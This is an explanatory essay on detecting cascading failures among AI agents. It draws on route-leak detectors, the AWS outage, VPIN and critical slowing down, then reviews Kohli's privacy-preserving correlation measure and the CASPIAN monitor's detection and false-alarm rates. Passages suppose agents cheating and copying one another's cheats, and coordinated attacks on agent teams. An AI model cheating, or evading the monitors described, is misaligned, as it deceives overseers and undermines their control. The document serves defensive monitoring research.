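Internet routing is unusually easy to watch from outside, because every announced route lists the networks it crosses and public collectors such as RouteViews record these announcements. APNIC's *Ephemeral leaks and automated BGP route leak detection* (2026) describes how detectors search these records for leaks. One detector, which the engineer Jared Mauch built in 2007 and which is still running, counts how many carriers on each path buy service from no other network. A route that obeys the export condition climbs to the top of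 the hierarchy, crosses at most one link between such carriers and comes back down, so it contains at most two of them, and a third is evidence of a leak. Cloudflare's Radar website catches more leaks by first working out which networks are customers, providers or peers of one another.

Both detectors check each announcement on its own, which causes many alarms about harmless leaks. Some of the replacement routes that networks try after a withdrawal break the export condition, but only briefly. On 31 March 2026, Radar reported a leak that, as seen from one network, lasted less than a second each time it appeared. Another the next day lasted just over two seconds, and one that Mauch's detector flagged in April lasted just under a minute.

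People can easily read too much into such alarms. In January 2026 a security engineer drew attention to strange routes through Venezuelan networks at the time of a military operation. Cloudflare thought these route leaks were probably benign, and APNIC found that the main one was a brief variant of an earlier leak.

A detector could filter out most of this noise by tracking how long each leaked route lasts and how far it spreads. Waiting one minute would have removed all three alarms from March and April, and would have delayed a warning about Cloudflare's own 25-minute leak by only a minute. Brief leaks are still worth recording. Alexander Azimov, who helped design ASPA, points out that they show which networks would let a serious leak through. Similarly, an agent that accepts a false claim and soon drops it has done no damage, but its owner has learned that a check is missing.

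### When the monitoring fails too

On 7 December 2021, Amazon's engineers lost monitoring data during an outage they were trying to fix. AWS (2021) explains that it ran monitoring and some other basic services on an internal network, separate from the one that runs customers' programs. At 7:30 a.m. Pacific time, an automatic increase in one service's capacity caused a surge of connections from programs on the internal network. The surge overloaded the devices that join the two networks, and retries kept them overloaded. The programs should have waited longer after each failure before retrying, but a hidden fault prevented this.

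The congestion cut off the engineers' live monitoring data, so they had to work from logs. These showed DNS errors, and by 9:28 a.m. the engineers had moved the DNS traffic elsewhere, which reduced the congestion but did not end it. Their tools for installing changes also ran on the internal network, which slowed the repair. The devices did not fully recover until 2:22 p.m., almost seven hours after the start. The monitoring service that AWS sells to customers was also delayed and lost some data.

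A supervising agent that runs on the same model as the agents it watches could fail in the same way. A simple program on separate equipment would be a useful addition, even if it only counted messages and raised an alarm when they stopped arriving.

### VPIN and the 2010 crash

The best-known claim that a monitor could have predicted a market crash concerns the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010), in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*, reported that a measure called VPIN had risen in the hours and days beforehand. VPIN is meant to show when trading has become so one-sided that market makers are likely to lose money and withdraw. López de Prado told a reporter that it could have given two hours' warning, according to press quotations in Andersen and Bondarenko's *VPIN under Ideal Trade Classification*.

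To calculate VPIN, the researchers divided trading in the E-mini into buckets of 40,000 contracts, about a fiftieth of a normal day's volume. They counted all the contracts traded in a minute as purchases if the price rose and as sales if it fell. A bucket's imbalance is the absolute difference between its purchases and sales, divided by its size. VPIN is the average imbalance over the last 50 buckets.

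In *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, Andersen and Bondarenko (2011) repeated the calculation and got a value of about 0.53 just before the crash. VPIN had been higher than that on 26 earlier days since January 2008, so an alarm set at this level would have gone off about once a month. VPIN reached its record only after the crash was over.

They also found that VPIN rises automatically when trading speeds up. If a bucket fills within one minute, its contracts are all counted as buys or all counted as sells, and the imbalance is 1. If it takes ten equally busy minutes to fill and the price moves up or down at random each minute, the average imbalance is about 0.25. Buckets were filling in less than a minute during the worst of the crash, so VPIN would have risen sharply even if buying and selling had been balanced.

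Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014), in a reply also called *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, objected that this criticism concerned a method they did not advocate. They had since adopted another way of separating purchases from sales. But Andersen and Bondarenko tested that version too and found its level before the crash even less remarkable, since it had been higher on 49 earlier days. Andersen and Bondarenko have the better case on VPIN's value for monitoring, because VPIN was high that afternoon but did not stand out from many days without a crash. None of the other measures they examined, including trading volume and the VIX, a standard index of expected volatility, gave a clear warning either.

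### Slower recovery before a tipping point

Some researchers hope to find a warning sign that works for many kinds of system. As a system approaches certain tipping points, it takes longer to recover from small disturbances, which is called critical slowing down. The loop gain g shows why. Suppose that a share g of any deviation remains after each step, and that every step also adds a random push with variance s². Once the variance V of the deviations is steady, it satisfies

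V = g²V + s², so V = s² / (1 − g²)

Successive readings have a correlation equal to the gain, g. As g approaches 1, successive readings become more alike, but they also swing over a wider range. The table uses s² = 1.

| Loop gain | Steps until a tenth of a disturbance is left | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 230 | 50 |

An operator could look for these changes without knowing what causes the feedback, which would help with agents whose interactions nobody understands. But the method depends on conditions worsening slowly. A sudden shock can push a system past its limit while its response to small disturbances is still normal. The MongoDB servers recovered from a nine-second loss of processing power but not from a ten-second one, and their recovery had not slowed beforehand. The computers that crashed in the CrowdStrike outage had been working normally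 until the file arrived. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) concludes that collapses caused purely by chance may never be detectable in advance.

Even where the theory applies, the warning signs can be too faint to use. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues studied ten beehives in northern Italy, five of which collapsed after mites infested them (*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, 2026). Models of bee colonies have the kind of tipping point the theory requires, but in simulations one year of data gave no reliable signal, and even under ideal conditions it took about 1,600 days to get one.

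Temperature in the real hives often became more variable and more correlated over time, but this happened in healthy colonies too. With readings every 20 minutes, a trend of rising variance ranked a hive that later failed above one that survived in 53% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. A fall in average temperature did so in 66%. Ten hives are too few to fix these percentages precisely, but the results don't support the more elaborate measures.

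Past successes of the method may also be misleading. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, point out that researchers often choose systems to study because they collapsed. In simulations, systems that had collapsed purely by chance showed false warning signs unusually often. In one simulation from *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), a variance alarm sensitive enough to catch 90% of collapses also went off in 49% of the cases where none was coming.

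Agents produce data much faster than bees, so their operators would not need years of records. They could also create small disturbances on purpose, for example by delaying 1% of messages, and measure how long the system takes to recover. If recovery started taking longer, that would be a good reason to reduce the load or loosen the connections between agents, but a quick recovery would not show that the system could survive a large shock.

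### A signal for each mechanism

Since no general warning sign is reliable, it makes more sense to watch for particular mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Signal | Who holds the data | Time to act | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated strategies | Similar actions beyond what shared facts explain | Exchanges, banks and advice platforms, each for its own customers | Months to measure, minutes in a crash | Delay to sensible trades |
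| Overload | Retries per new request, and age of the oldest one waiting | The overloaded service | Seconds | Refusal of requests that would have succeeded |
| Copying | New copies per copied error | Whoever runs the agents' shared record | One or two rounds of work | Honest work held for review |
| Shared dependency | Share of essential agents on one model or data source | Suppliers, and customers for their own agents | Before the next update | An unnecessary second supplier |

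Correlation between agents' actions is the hardest signal to interpret, because agents should act alike when they all learn something true and important. Suppose news of a certain kind normally leads 70% of 1,000 agents to sell. If the agents decide independently, the share that sells will rarely differ from 70% by more than three percentage points. If 95% sell, something other than the news is probably making them act alike. This test requires a record of how agents normally respond, and there may be none for the sort of event that causes a crash.

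An overload is easier to recognise, although the most obvious measure, the amount of work completed, can mislead. In the earlier example of a server overwhelmed by retries, that measure would have looked healthy because the restarted server was working at full speed. Measuring how long requests had been waiting in the queue would have revealed the problem. Within about two and a half seconds of the server stopping, the wait had grown longer than customers' programs would tolerate, which is too fast for a person to respond.

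To detect copying, a monitor can track the growth per round discussed earlier, but it has to count only the errors that came from copying. Suppose ten agents cheat in one round and 14 in the next. If 12 of the 14 had seen another agent cheat, each cheat led to as many as 1.2 new ones on average, and hiding the cheats should slow the spread. If only four had, each cheat led to at most 0.4 new ones. Most of the cheating then has another cause, such as a faulty test, and cutting the links between agents would not remove it. If the number of cheats grows by a factor of 1.4 per round, it doubles in about two rounds, so a weekly audit would be far too late for agents that complete a round in minutes.

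The share of agents that rely on one supplier changes slowly, so checking it every few months is enough. It indicates how many agents would fail together, but not when. Overall market share can hide the danger, as it did with CrowdStrike, so an organisation should count how many of its essential agents rely on that supplier and check whether a second supplier gets its model or data from the first.

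### Measuring AI wealth advisers without pooling client data

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) proposes a way to measure correlation when companies cannot share their customers' records. The paper simulates a stock market in which AI agents manage money for many clients. Each agent forms a view of 20 large American shares, adjusts the client's portfolio and runs a daily risk check. Half the agents reduce their holdings when the market becomes volatile, and 30% halve theirs after a 15% loss.

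Each advice platform would rescale every client's net trade to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then add up the results. A cryptographic method would combine the platforms' totals without revealing any of them, and random noise would protect individual clients. As with the shared errors of language models, correlation makes the sum swing more widely. For N clients with an average correlation of r, the sum's average square is N + N(N − 1)r. With 1,000 clients whose trades are unrelated, the average square is 1,000, and the sum is typically about 32 in size. If r is 0.3, the average square is 300,700, and the sum is typically about 548. A regulator could therefore estimate the correlation from one number a day. The noise has little effect in a large population. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting in the test, it changed the result by about 0.2%.

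The measurement is slow, however. By Kohli's formula, the typical error after T days is at least √(2/T) of the estimate, which is 32% after 20 days and 5% after 800 days. That may be fast enough for deciding what rules the agents should follow, but not for catching a crash that lasts minutes.

Correlation between agents' trades also predicted the danger poorly. Kohli generated 240 markets with different settings, measured each during its first two and a half years, and tried to predict how far agents' trading would push prices down in the worst weeks of the remaining period. The correlation explained 1% of the differences between markets, and the concentration of agents on a few models explained none. An index combining the size of swings in the agents' total orders, market volatility and the effect of orders on prices explained 56%.

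One reason is that the common scale removes the size of the trades. Another is that agents with similar views mostly moved money from one share to another. Heavy selling across the whole market came from risk rules that required many agents to cut their holdings at once. The concentration of agents on one provider mattered much more when false information reached that provider's agents. Prices fell by 1.05% when the provider had 80% of the agents, compared with 0.19% when it had 10%.

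Monitoring ordinary volatility would have revealed almost none of the agents' effect, although that effect was large on the worst days. Annual volatility was 19.5% without the agents and 19.7% when they held 15% of the market.

Kohli also tested a circuit breaker that limits the agents' trading once their total orders reach a set share of normal daily volume. The table shows, for each setting, how much the breaker reduced the severe falls that agents caused and how often it acted.

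| Trips at | Then limits agents to | Reduction in severe falls | Days on which it acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of volume | 5% | 59% | 54.4% |
| 20% | 10% | 35% | 14.6% |
| 30% | 15% | 27% | 10.2% |
| 20%, with slower trading and varied risk rules | 10% | 63% | 0.7% |

The tightest setting restricted trading on more than half of all days, which is too often for an emergency measure. The combination in the last row is much more attractive. Agents spread each trade over five days and used different thresholds for their risk rules, so the breaker was rarely needed, and clients' risk-adjusted returns were not measurably lower. Varying the rules, which requires no monitoring, reduced severe falls by 52% on its own.

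Privacy noise can cause false alarms in the breaker even when it barely affects the measurement. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, noise made the 20% breaker act on 23 more days in every 100, and the reduction in severe falls shrank from 41% to 24%. With ten million clients, the noise made no difference.

These results come from simulated agents that follow fixed rules, because large-scale data on real agents does not yet exist. The index also had an advantage, since Kohli derived its formula from the same model that generated the test markets. And the model has no arbitrageurs, who might buy what the agents sell or sell ahead of them. The finding that varied rules help is more believable than the exact percentages, because it matches what happened when similar funds all had to sell in August 2007.

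### CASPIAN: tracing influence through a team of agents

A monitor inside one organisation can use much more detailed records. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that monitors four channels through which agents affect one another: messages, shared memory, tools, and signs of how a task is running, such as delays and errors. After each turn, for every pair of agents that can interact, the program estimates how much one agent's activity helps to predict the other's behaviour, beyond what the other's own history would predict.

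The program arranges these estimates in a table and calculates the strength of the two main patterns of influence, λ₁ and λ₂. In a healthy team, one pattern usually dominates, for example a coordinator giving instructions. The relative gap between the two is

1 − λ₂/λ₁

In a cascade, influence grows and the gap narrows as agents begin to reinforce one another through several routes. After attacks that made agents act together, the gap shrank by 85%. When the program detects both changes, it monitors the team more closely. It raises an alarm immediately if there is a strong enough route through the team and either the pattern has changed abruptly or influence is spread over several channels. Otherwise it continues monitoring for 1 divided by the gap turns, so a gap of 0.2 means five turns. It then raises an alarm if the signs were present in at least half of those turns and an abrupt change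 or a spread across channels occurred during that period.

Venkatesh and colleagues tested the monitor on 558 attacks and 169 harmless tasks in each of four software frameworks. The monitor caught 79% of attacks at a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless runs. It caught 61% when it could see only messages. In one framework, AutoGen, it caught 87%, compared with 65% for the best competing method that worked during a run and 71% for an AI model that read the whole transcript afterwards. It added less than 1% to the running time.

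The program detects cascades early, with live alarms coming within five turns of the start in 74% of attacks. The 5% false-alarm rate comes from scoring completed runs, so the rate for live alarms could be higher. The program does not predict cascades, because before an attack began, teams in which it would succeed looked almost the same as teams in which it would fail.

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, most alarms would also be false if cascades were rare. If an organisation ran 10,000 tasks a day and ten of them contained a cascade, the program would catch about eight and raise about 500 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 60 would be real.

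The program also correctly identified the agent where an attack started in 73% to 86% of cases, depending on the framework and the set of tests. It correctly named all three of the starting agent, the main relay and the strongest amplifier in only 33% to 51% of cases. This accuracy is useful to an investigator but too low for removing agents automatically.

All the cascades in these tests began with a deliberate attack, and an ordinary mistake that agents pass on unknowingly might be harder to detect. One agent's behavior can also predict another's without influencing it. If two connected agents read the same false report and one reacts a turn later, the first to react may appear to have misled the second. The largest obstacle is that the program needs logs from every channel. One company can collect these for its own agents, but if the agents belonged to five companies, the logs would be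 split among them.

### Automatic limits and human intervention

Whether a limit should act without a person depends on how fast the damage grows and how much harm a mistaken intervention would do. Amazon's engineers needed longer to trace the October 2025 outage to DNS than the crypto exchanges took to make most of their forced closures. People cannot be the first defence against failures that fast. They are much better at finding the cause, and an automatic limit can act before the cause is known.

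CASPIAN raises about 63 false alarms for each real one, so automatically stopping the whole team is worthwhile only if an unchecked cascade does more than 63 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop. A cascade in a payment system might do that much harm, but one in a team writing a report would not. Holding one suspicious message until somebody reads it disrupts the work far less, so it can be justified even when most alarms are false.

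A sensible system would therefore respond in stages. It could always limit retries, and it could slow the agents down when copied errors or similar orders rise unusually. If the rise is more extreme, it could pause the agents briefly, as the futures exchange paused trading in 2010. A person would decide whether to remove an agent, reverse its work or restart the system. Designers should be especially cautious about automatic removal, because health checks made the AWS outage worse by removing working machines.

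Somebody also has to decide in advance whether a limit should block everything or let everything through when it loses its data. Cloudflare makes this decision for each of its services. It is probably better to let agents continue reading public web pages, but it is better to stop them from transferring money.

### Agent identifiers, shared logs and incident reports

Tracing a cascade across companies would require messages between agents to carry a record of the agents that handled them, similar to the list of networks on an internet route. A useful record would identify each agent's owner, its model and version, and the task it is working on. A message that repeats a claim would also keep a reference to where the claim came from.

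With such records, an investigator could tell whether 50 agents made the same mistake because they copied one another or all received the same model update. The owner's name would also matter, because one person may run many agents, as on Moltbook. Identifiers would need signatures, because an attacker could otherwise copy a trusted agent's name.

Companies have good reasons not to share complete logs, which contain customers' data and trade secrets, but they could share summaries. Totals like those Kohli proposes are enough to measure correlation and the volume of orders, and a service can publish its retry rate without naming any customer. Tracing an error from agent to agent requires more detail, but companies could keep those logs themselves, in a common format with accurate times, and release the relevant part to an investigator after a failure. Live detection across companies would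 be harder, because they would have to share the records while the cascade is still spreading.

Incident reports would help people learn which signals are worth watching. Huang and colleagues' study of metastable failures relied mainly on outage reports that companies published. A report on an agent failure should give the time of each step, the models and data sources involved, what the monitors showed and what stopped the spread. Reports should also cover near misses and include the same measurements from ordinary days. Otherwise researchers will repeat the error that Boettiger and Hastings describe, and choose warning signs that appear just as often when nothing goes wrong.
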